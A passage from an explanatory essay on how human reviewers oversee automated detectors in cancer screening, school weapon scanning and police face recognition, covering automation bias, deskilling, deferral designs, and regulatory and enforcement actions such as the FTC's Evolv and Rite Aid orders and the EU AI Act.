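These differences are very large, but they don't mean that inexperienced radiologists would miss four cancers in five, because choosing a neighbouring category counted as an error even if it wouldn't have changed what happened to the patient. The columns also cover different mammograms, so the choice of images could explain some of the gap. Sánchez adds that the researchers invented the suggestions, so the experiment measured how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from AI, rather than to a tool used in hospitals.

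A newer experiment fixes some of these problems. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes the study, which a University of Nottingham team published in July 2026. Ten readers examined mammograms without a commercial detector and then, six weeks later, with it. Their median experience was 14 years, according to *Automation bias in action*, a conference abstract on the same work by Taib, Partridge and colleagues.

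On the 14 cancers that the software missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the software and 39% with it. Eye tracking showed that they also looked at these cases slightly less when using it, averaging 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47. That difference seems too small to explain a fall of 32 percentage points. The readers may have looked at the cancers and then dismissed them because the software had not flagged them.

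The software's false alarms had the opposite effect. Readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39% on the 14 healthy cases that the software wrongly marked, probably because each mark came with a score from 0 to 100, and low scores may have reassured them. In one case, six of the ten readers wrongly recalled a healthy woman when they worked without the software. The software put three marks on her mammograms, with scores of only 35, 35 and 10, and only two readers recalled her when they used it.

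The study was a small pilot. The software was wrong on 28 of the 60 cases, far more often than it would be in a clinic, and readers always did the unaided reading first. Still, it suggests that experience does little to protect against a detector's misses. Experience may help more with false alarms, because a false mark shows an expert where to check, while a miss doesn't. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging arteries in brain scans. Inexperienced readers rated 19 out of 30 scans as clear without the AI, but only 7 when the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm. The very experienced readers rated 19 out of 30 as clear both with and without the AI.

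Some errors that look like automation bias would have happened anyway, so measuring the bias requires a comparison group that doesn't see the AI's suggestions. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised study, had an AI suggest diagnoses to doctors during mock consultations. When the suggestion was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 cases (57%). In the comparison group, the AI ran in the background where doctors couldn't see it, and their first diagnosis still matched its wrong suggestion in 19 of 47 cases (40%). The difference between the groups could be due to chance.

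### Better on average, worse on the machine's mistakes

In other research, radiologists do better with a detector. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer, and their average area under the ROC curve was larger with AI support. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) reports that 12 radiologists took part and that the software did not significantly change their reading time.

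This doesn't contradict the Nottingham study, which deliberately included many of the software's errors. Suppose a detector marks 85 of every 100 cancers and misses 15. At the Nottingham rates, readers would find about 11 of those 15 without the software and about six with it. If the marks helped them find more than about five extra cancers among the other 85, they would still find more cancers overall. A hospital could therefore be right to buy a detector that makes its radiologists worse at catching the detector's mistakes, but it would be wrong to expect them to catch those mistakes as often as they would without it.

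### Accepting too much and dismissing too much

Anchoring means starting from a suggested answer and adjusting it too little. It is easiest to see when people record a judgement before and after seeing the AI's output. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* compared radiology trainees' judgements in this way and asked why they changed their minds. The trainees sometimes changed a rating because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and sometimes because they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI, so some had evidently become surer of an answer without finding anything new in the image.

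In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mainly of nurses, participants trusted incorrect recommendations less than correct ones but still accepted half of the incorrect ones. The paper suggests that accepting a recommendation may be easier than checking it or working out an answer. It contrasts this result with a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists, who relied mostly on their own judgement.

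Alert fatigue is the opposite problem. After many false alarms, people start to dismiss alerts, including correct ones, without examining them properly. Which problem a reviewer has probably depends on what she has come to expect from the detector. Fewer than 1% of Baltimore County's gun alerts required anyone to notify the police, so a reviewer who cancelled every alert would nearly always be right. A radiologist who always agreed with the "normal" tags in PRAIM, the German screening study, would also nearly always have been right. Both have good reason to expect that nothing is wrong, and that expectation could make them miss the rare gun or cancer.

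Frequent alerts also take time. In the Nottingham study, the median reading time was 25 seconds when the software displayed no marks and 34 seconds when it displayed four or more. A radiologist with a fixed number of mammograms to read has to make up those nine seconds by spending less time on other patients or taking a shorter break.

Reviewers may also lack the authority to disagree, or feel that they lack it. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), the computer scientist Allan Tucker points out that a doctor who overrules an AI and turns out to be wrong has to defend that decision, so agreeing can feel safer. An employer could make disagreeing safer by investigating the AI errors that reviewers approve as thoroughly as the reviewers' own errors.

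### Is the combination better than either alone?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each had measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone and the two together. Because the tasks used different scales, the team converted every result into Hedges' $g$, which is roughly

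$$g=\frac{\text{average score of the combination}-\text{average score of the comparison}}{\text{standard deviation of the scores}}$$

If scores on a test have a standard deviation of 10 points, a $g$ of −0.23 means that the combination scored 2.3 points lower.

| Comparison | $g$ | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
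| The same, where people were better than the AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

AI usually helped people, but on average, using whichever was more accurate alone would have produced better results than combining them. As the last two rows show, adding AI helped when people were more accurate than the AI, but adding people made the results worse when the AI was more accurate.

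Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Their explanation is that people who are good at a task can also tell when to overrule the AI. Participants who spotted fake reviews little better than chance probably overruled it at the wrong times. This seems plausible, and it is a problem for anyone who wants a reviewer to supervise a more accurate detector.

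The comparison is a little unfair to the combinations. Researchers identify the better of the two after seeing the results, whereas a hospital has to choose in advance. Most of the experiments also measured overall performance, but an employer may want a reviewer mainly to prevent rare disasters, such as armed police confronting a student. A reviewer who slightly lowered average accuracy could still be worth having if she reliably prevented such disasters.

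The AI in these experiments is now old, and newer systems are more accurate at many tasks. The pattern in the table suggests that this makes it harder for people to improve on the AI's decisions. People already have this trouble with face matching. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (2026) reviews several earlier studies in which people with AI advice decided whether two photographs showed the same person. They did not outperform the AI alone in any of the studies.

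### Do doctors lose the skill to work without it?

To catch what a detector misses, a doctor must be able to find it unaided, and people can lose skills they stop practising. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked for this loss of skill at four Polish centres that introduced a polyp detector in late 2021. The centres used the software only on some dates, so the doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The study compared roughly the three months before the software arrived with the three months after.

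| | Colonoscopies | Share with at least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before, without AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| After, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower. If the software caused this decline, the trials that found a large benefit from such detectors are also harder to interpret. Someone who saw only the last two rows would conclude that the AI raised detection by about 3 points, although the doctors had done at least as well before they had the AI.

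But the study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, suggests that a heavier workload could explain the fall. The team had no data on how long doctors took to withdraw the camera, which would have helped show whether they were rushing. Osmani also doubts that doctors with an average of over 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. They may have changed their habits instead, for instance by waiting for the software's boxes even on days when it was off.

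van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the study, prefer to call this "skill reallocation". If software reliably finds polyps, doctors can spend less effort on finding them and more on exposing the whole lining of the bowel. The letter argues that this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the software is off or wrong. In their reply, the Polish team described their own work as a way to generate hypotheses rather than a definitive result.

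Two other studies found no loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. It measured the share of colonoscopies in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
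|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors did worse because they were still using AI in their other colonoscopies, and that the effect may disappear once the software is gone. But a Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), weakens this explanation. It found no decline in unaided detection over three years at a centre where half the rooms had the software. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, welcomes the result but cautions that it comes from a single centre and that developers of the software were on the research team.

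The difference may be partly due to what the researchers counted. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy stayed almost the same (0.062 before and 0.063 after), so the doctors were probably overlooking less serious ones. Many of these would be under 5 millimetres, and the researchers in Norway didn't count polyps that small. Missing only small polyps would do less harm.

Losing a skill is also different from never acquiring it. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better on their own than those who had trained without it. This is encouraging, but the study was retrospective and included only six doctors.

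### Judging first, or judging only the hard cases

If seeing the machine's answer distorts a reviewer's judgement, an obvious remedy is to have her judge first. PRAIM's safety net worked this way and led to 204 cancer diagnoses, but the study had no group that saw the alerts first, so we can't tell how much the order helped. Judging first doesn't prevent automation bias altogether. In a Milan study described in AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*, radiologists changed their decisions to follow deliberately wrong AI advice in about a third of cases. Judging first also saves no work, because the reviewer has to examine every case as if the machine weren't there.

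Deferral saves work because the machine decides the cases with very low or very high scores and passes only the rest to a person. For example, a system with two thresholds might clear every scan that scores below 0.1, recall the patient if the scan scores above 0.9, and send the rest to a radiologist. Only three of the experiments in the meta-analysis divided a task between people and AI in advance. On average, the combination beat the better of the two working alone by a $g$ of 0.22, but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could be substantial in either direction.

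Deferral should also weaken the low-prevalence effect. If nobody had read the 59% of PRAIM examinations that the software tagged as normal, the cancer rate among the examinations radiologists read would have risen from about 7 per 1,000 to about 16. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that such a change may unconsciously shift a radiologist's threshold. She might then find more cancers, but she might also recall more healthy women.

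When a detector defers only its uncertain cases to people, nobody reviews its confident mistakes. Deferral therefore suits a detector whose confidence falls when it is likely to be wrong, which was not true of most of the multimodal models that researchers tested in fog. Operators should also have people check a random sample of the cases the machine decided alone, or nobody will know how many targets it missed.

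### Slipping known targets into the work

Reviewers might stay alert if they saw targets more often. Airports already insert pictures of fictional weapons into X-ray images of real bags. But in the laboratory, the low-prevalence effect has been hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including slower responses and having two people search together. The only one that helped was adding short bursts of searching in which targets were common and searchers learned whether they had been right. It also increased false alarms, which suggests that part of the improvement came from searchers being more willing to report a target.

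*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted cases did not improve sensitivity over the usual alternative, a second reader. More recently, *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reported that motivation and deliberately inaccurate feedback both helped. But a hospital is unlikely to lie to its radiologists about their results for long, and they would stop believing the feedback once they found out.

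Inserted cases are still useful for measuring how reviewers perform. A school district that never sees a real gun has no other easy way to find out whether its reviewers would confirm one. It could add a few staged clips to each week's alerts and count how many the reviewers cancel. It would have to make sure that a confirmed test clip could never reach the police.

### Do explanations help?

Explaining a detector's output in terms a reviewer understands may help her catch more errors, as many designers hope. It can also make a wrong answer more convincing, especially if the explanation sounds like something a colleague would say.

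Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor confidence levels made a significant difference on average. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the same 74 papers and found that the average may hide two opposite effects. The human–AI combination tended to do better than the best of the human or the AI alone when participants received explanations and learned whether their answers were right, and worse when they received explanations without that feedback. This makes sense, because people need to see some explanations turn out wrong to learn what a bad one looks like. But the studies also differed in other ways, and the paper calls for experiments that vary feedback directly.

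Newer findings on breast imaging are also mixed. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that explanations help less experienced readers more, but warns in its headline that AI can also make an error more persuasive. To learn which effect is stronger, researchers need to test whether explanations make reviewers reject more wrong answers without also rejecting more right ones. Asking reviewers whether they trust the system more isn't enough, since the nurses in the pilot study accepted advice that they trusted less.

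A plain warning may be a simpler option. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, 175 students played doctors who had to diagnose an invented disease from pictures of tissue. Some were told that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, some that it was right 80% of the time, and others were told nothing about it. The two statements describe the same accuracy, but the paper concludes that warning people about errors makes them less likely to adopt the AI's bias. A student in a short experiment may take such a warning more seriously than a radiologist who has seen it every day for a year.

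## Who checks the detectors, and what must they prove?

A reviewer judges one alert at a time, so she can't tell whether the detector was good enough to buy in the first place. That job falls to regulators, buyers and courts, and the law demands much more of some developers than of others:

| Detector | Before sale or use | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour detector (US) | A regulator must authorise it | Makers must report deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions |
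| School weapon detector (US) | Usually no legal duty to test it | Lawsuits and consumer-protection cases |
| Driver-assistance system (US) | Makers certify that the car meets federal standards, which don't test how well the software drives | Crash reports, investigations and recalls |
| Police face recognition (England and Wales) | Each force largely decides for itself | Data-protection audits, with a new watchdog planned |

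### Medical detectors

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates most software for detecting disease in medical images. By mid-2025 it had authorised more than 1,200 devices that use AI, about three-quarters of them for radiology. Nearly all went through the 510(k) route, in which the developer shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. This means that the new product has the same purpose and is at least as safe and effective. A developer with no similar product to cite can use the De Novo route, as the makers of the retinopathy detector tested on 900 people did in 2018. The FDA reserves its strictest review, premarket approval, for the riskiest devices.

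Developers usually test an image detector on stored images from patients with known diagnoses. They may also ask radiologists to read the same images with and without the software. The proportion of patients with disease is far higher in these test sets than in a screening clinic, so the tests don't show what share of alerts would be correct in practice. They also don't show whether patients would be better off.

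In 2021 Wu and colleagues examined the FDA's public summaries for 130 AI devices authorised between 2015 and 2020. For 126 of them, the only studies were retrospective, which means they used data hospitals had already collected. The summaries for 93 devices didn't report testing at more than one site. Developers may have given the FDA more evidence than the summaries include, but hospitals can't check unpublished evidence.

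The FDA cleared an early version of Transpara in 2018, but the MASAI trial didn't report its results on interval cancers until 2026. Waiting for those results would have kept the software out of American hospitals for more than seven years. No developer can run a trial of 100,000 women for every new version, either. It seems reasonable to let detectors onto the market with weaker evidence, provided somebody keeps measuring how well they work.

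The American system does a poor job of tracking mistakes by detectors already in use. Manufacturers have to report malfunctions, but a missed cancer doesn't look like a malfunction. It is discovered a year or two later, if at all, and the doctor who finds it has little reason to look up the software's result for an old mammogram.

A developer that significantly changes a device normally needs a new authorisation. Since 2022 it has also been able to submit a "predetermined change control plan", which lists the changes it intends to make, the tests it will run and the results it must achieve. For example, it might plan to retrain its network on images from a new brand of scanner and release the update only if sensitivity and specificity stay above set levels. Such plans let developers adapt detectors to new equipment, but they don't protect against a distribution shift that nobody planned for.

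Some software avoids all of this. Epic supplied its sepsis model to hospitals without FDA authorisation, and outside researchers had to find its faults.

### Buying a weapon detector

The Transportation Security Administration tests scanners before American airports can use them. No agency does the same for schools, so a district has to rely on the vendor, any outside tests and its own trials.

Outside tests aren't always independent. In 2021 a sports-security centre at the University of Southern Mississippi tested Evolv's walk-through scanners at an Ohio stadium. NBC Chicago's *FTC finds Evolv 'made false claims,' 'misrepresented' weapons detectors' capabilities* says that Evolv released a 25-page report in which the scanners did fairly well, but withheld a 52-page version. According to the longer version, the scanners detected knives 58% of the time and missed two very small handguns. It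 became public because someone mistakenly released it to IPVM, a security research firm, in response to a records request. The university refused to give NBC a copy. Computing's *FTC moves against AI scanner company over deceptive claims* adds that Evolv claimed the British government had tested and approved its scanners, which the BBC found to be untrue.

A school could still learn how well the scanners worked by using them, but its contract might stop it from doing much about the results. Melissa Holyoak, one of the regulators who later dealt with the company, writes in her *Concurring and Dissenting Statement* (Holyoak, 2024) that Evolv's multi-year school contracts had no right of cancellation, and that Evolv could recover the fees for the whole term from a school that left early. A school with such a contract has little reason to measure false alarms carefully, since it has to pay either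 way. Hempfield, the Pennsylvania school that tried a Wi-Fi detector while keeping its old scanner, could by contrast act on what it found.

Sole-source purchases, in which a buyer negotiates with one vendor and invites no rival bids, also limit what anyone learns about the detectors. CBS News reports that Baltimore City's schools bought their Evolv system this way, for more than $5 million. The city council's safety committee planned to review the contract only after the scanners were in 27 schools. With competing bids, the district could have tested each vendor's machine on the same bags. A sole-source purchase can be legitimate if only one company makes a suitable product, but then a trial matters even more.

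A cautious buyer could write into the contract a test at its own doors before it pays, a right to leave if the false alarm rate exceeds an agreed level, ownership of the alert logs, and permission to publish them. Without the last two, the public may depend on journalists for this information. NBC had to ask a district in Rockford, Illinois, for its data to find out that scanners costing more than $2.5 million had detected five knives and repeatedly flagged laptops.

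### The Evolv and Rite Aid orders

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, can act after a detector has failed. In November 2024 it accused Evolv of falsely claiming that its scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless belongings and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. The FTC cited the 2022 stabbing in Utica, and said that when school officials then raised the scanners' sensitivity, the false alarm rate reached 50%. It also alleged that Evolv helped draft the stadium report and removed negative findings from it.

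A court approved the settlement that December. Under the order, attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), Evolv can still advertise its accuracy. Its claims about detection, false alarms, speed, labour costs or testing must not be misleading, and they must be backed by "Competent and Reliable Evidence", which means objective tests by qualified people using accepted methods. The order sets no minimum detection rate and doesn't require any testing if Evolv makes no such claims.

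The order also gave some schools 60 days to cancel contracts they had signed between April 2022 and June 2023. It excluded any school or district that had run a pilot of at least 30 days, bought 15 or more scanners, or added scanners more than 45 days after it started using them, presumably because these buyers had had a chance to see the product work. But the 15-scanner threshold excluded the districts with the most money at stake, including any that equipped 27 schools at once.

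Evolv neither admitted nor denied the allegations. It told NBC that the FTC hadn't challenged the "core efficacy" of its products, only past marketing. The legal charge did concern marketing, but the FTC alleged that the scanners had missed weapons and flagged laptops, which is hard to separate from efficacy.

The FTC's case against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, was about using a detector rather than selling one. The FTC alleged that between 2012 and 2020 Rite Aid ran face recognition in hundreds of stores to spot suspected shoplifters, using tens of thousands of images, many of poor quality. The system produced thousands of false matches, and some matched customers to people whose original offence was thousands of miles away. Employees responded by following customers, searching them, telling them to leave or calling the police. False matches were more likely in stores in mainly Black and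 Asian neighbourhoods. Rite Aid had not tested the software's accuracy before using it or tracked how often it was wrong.

The FTC (2023) charged Rite Aid with unfair practices rather than deception, a charge that can be brought against a buyer that never advertised anything. The order banned the company from using face recognition for surveillance for five years and made it delete the images and any algorithms built from them. If Rite Aid uses other automated biometric surveillance, it has to tell customers when it enrols them or acts against them, answer complaints in writing, and stop if it can't control the risks. Baker Botts' *FTC Settles with Rite Aid over Facial Recognition* adds that the required monitoring programme includes written assessments, testing and training.

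Rite Aid closed its last stores in 2025, so the order now matters mainly as an example. The Record quotes Commissioner Alvaro Bedoya calling the order a "baseline" for what companies should do.

Neither order included a fine. An FTC spokesperson told Retail Dive that a 2021 Supreme Court decision had removed one of the agency's best ways to obtain money. Holyoak relied on the same decision when she argued that the FTC had no power to give Evolv's customers a right to cancel, although she supported the rest of that order. Orders without fines may not do much to deter a vendor that can profit from a bold claim.

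### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act instead sets duties in advance. It lists "high-risk" uses, including remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance without their involvement). Medical detectors can also be high-risk if they need outside assessment under EU device law. A camera system that detects only guns doesn't obviously fall under any listed use.

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret and overrule the system's output, and stop the system. These aims are sensible, but the article doesn't require anyone to measure how many errors the overseers catch.

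For remote biometric identification, Article 14 also requires at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. This would help with careless mistakes, but much less when two strangers look alike, because both reviewers see the same misleading pair of faces. The law lets governments waive the second person for policing, migration and border control if they consider the requirement disproportionate, and those are the uses where a false match can do the most harm.

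The Act bans police from using live face recognition in public places except to search for certain victims and missing people, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes. A court or independent authority must normally approve each use in advance, and a country must pass its own law before its police can use these exceptions.

The ban has applied since February 2025, but Article 14 doesn't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems. The duties for listed uses such as biometric identification now start on 2 December 2027 instead of in August 2026, and those for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover start on 2 August 2028.

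### Police face recognition in Britain and the United States

Britain has no specific law on police face recognition. Computer Weekly's *Met pushes ahead with major facial-recognition expansion* (2026) says London's Metropolitan Police relies on its own policy and a "patchwork" of data-protection rules and common-law powers. New Statesman's *Who polices policing AI?* (2026) reports that other forces also largely decide for themselves how to buy, test and use AI.

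London officers stopped Shaun Thompson because facial recognition software had matched him to a photograph of his brother. He and the director of Big Brother Watch challenged the Metropolitan Police's policy in court. The High Court dismissed the case on 21 April 2026, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition rollout widens as police oversight rules take shape*. The court found that the policy constrained officers enough to be lawful, which doesn't establish that the software is accurate enough.

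The government plans to legislate anyway. In November 2026 the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announced an independent watchdog. Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight* reports that the watchdog would be able to pause deployments, and that police would need independent test results showing that their software doesn't discriminate by age, gender or race. This would be an improvement, but the rules depend on a Police Reform Bill that ministers haven't yet put before Parliament. Biometric Update's *UK biometrics commissioner warns facial recognition oversight plans lack detail* reports that the commissioner, William Webster, has asked what powers the watchdog will have and whether it will have enough money and expertise.

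The government also wants to buy the technology centrally. Biometric Update's *Live facial recognition procurement under scrutiny in UK policing inquiry* notes that this could bring common requirements for accuracy and testing. A bad choice would then affect every force.

Retrospective facial-recognition searches may need more attention, though live cameras get most of it. British police run over 25,000 retrospective searches a month. When the data-protection regulator audited five forces in 2026, it found better compliance for live use than for retrospective use. In January 2026 police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer from Southampton, and held him for nearly ten hours after a search wrongly linked him to a burglary in Milton Keynes. Thames Valley Police said its officers had made their own visual assessment before the arrest. The force also told Choudhury in writing that bias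 in the software may have led to the arrest.

In the United States, Congress has passed no general law on police use of face recognition, but 15 states had some limits by the end of 2024. Montana generally requires a warrant for a face recognition search. Maryland restricts searches to serious crimes and doesn't let police arrest someone based on a match alone. Washington requires a person to review decisions with serious consequences.

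Virginia is unusual in requiring a test result. Its police may use only software that finds at least 98% of true matches in a relevant NIST test and performs similarly across demographic groups. To protect innocent people, Virginia would also need to limit the false-match rate for databases as large as those its police search.

### Does a human reviewer excuse a bad detector?

Many of these rules allow a risky tool as long as a person checks its output. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) argues that this condition can make things worse. Of the 41 laws, guidelines and related documents it examines, 20 restrict decisions made "solely" by machines, 14 emphasise human discretion and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. None of the seven, which include Washington's law, defines "meaningful" precisely.

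Green argues that people can't reliably catch an algorithm's mistakes. London officers, for example, judged live face recognition matches to be correct at three times the true rate. Green concludes that a rule relying on human review gives false reassurance and lets agencies adopt tools that should have been rejected on their own merits. It also lets an agency blame the reviewer when something goes wrong. After Detroit police wrongfully arrested a man over a false match, their chief blamed a "horrible investigation" and said that face recognition hadn't failed. According to Green, the chief had admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time.

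He would make agencies justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and then obtain public review and approval before they use it. He thinks an agency should improve or drop a tool it wouldn't trust without frequent human corrections.

The first step is a little too strong, because in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues combined, people did improve on the machine when they were better than it at the task. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) also describes the evidence as mixed. Drawing on theories of moral responsibility, it proposes that an effective overseer needs the power to change what happens, access to the relevant information, self-control and the right intentions. The reviewers at Kenwood had the information but not the power, since their cancellation didn't stop the police.

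There are also reasons to keep a person involved besides catching more errors. Someone has to answer for a decision to handcuff a teenager, and software can't. People also need a way to challenge a decision. *AI Ethics Principles in Practice* (2021) holds that anyone affected by an AI system's output should be able to question it and have errors corrected. Green replies that appeals come after the harm, and that many people lack the means or knowledge to use them. That's true, but Choudhury's complaint produced a written admission of possible bias, which may help prevent another wrongful arrest.

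Green doesn't want to abandon human oversight, so most of this is compatible with his proposal. Policy should change to reflect his argument that a reviewer's presence isn't evidence that a detector is safe. Omnilert defends its sensitive setting by saying that trained people check the alerts. This defence is good only if somebody has measured how well those people check alerts and what happens when they reject one.

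### What a public record would contain

Most of the disputes over detectors in schools and policing persist because nobody published the necessary counts. A useful record would have five kinds of entry:

| Entry | What to publish | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | Number of alerts and of cases examined, and the threshold | False alarm rate |
| Confirmed targets | Correct, wrong and unresolved alerts, counted separately | Positive predictive value |
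| Known misses | Targets found by other means, and the results of staged tests | Sensitivity |
| Response | Who acted, how quickly, and whether they searched, stopped or arrested anyone | Harm from false alarms |
| Outcome | Diagnoses, charges, convictions, injuries and complaints | Whether the alerts did any good |

British figures for live face recognition show why all five matter. In a six-month pilot in Croydon, more than 470,000 people passed the cameras, and the Metropolitan Police reported one false alert and over 170 arrests, or roughly one arrest for every 2,800 people. Hampshire's force scanned 406,001 faces and made 26 arrests, or one for every 15,600. Croydon may have had better software, a longer watchlist or simply more wanted people walking past. Without a count of misses, readers can't tell which of these explains the difference.

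Arrests alone are also a poor measure of success. Suffolk's police recorded four arrests during three deployments in August 2026, but two of those arrests came during a deployment in which the software raised no alerts. The government has acknowledged that it keeps no central record of the arrests or convictions that result from live face recognition. It plans a public registry of police AI, which will list the checks that forces made before using each tool, according to Computer Weekly's *Home Office announces sweeping police technology plans* (2026). The registry would be far more useful if it also recorded what happened after forces used each tool.

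Vendors may object that publishing misses would help attackers. That is a fair reason to keep secret where a school's cameras are or exactly which knife a scanner can't detect, but a weak one for hiding overall miss rates, which a district needs before it signs a contract. Small numbers can also identify people, so a school with two alerts a year might have to report through its district or state. Hospitals already do something similar when they send cases to cancer registries, which publish totals without naming patients.
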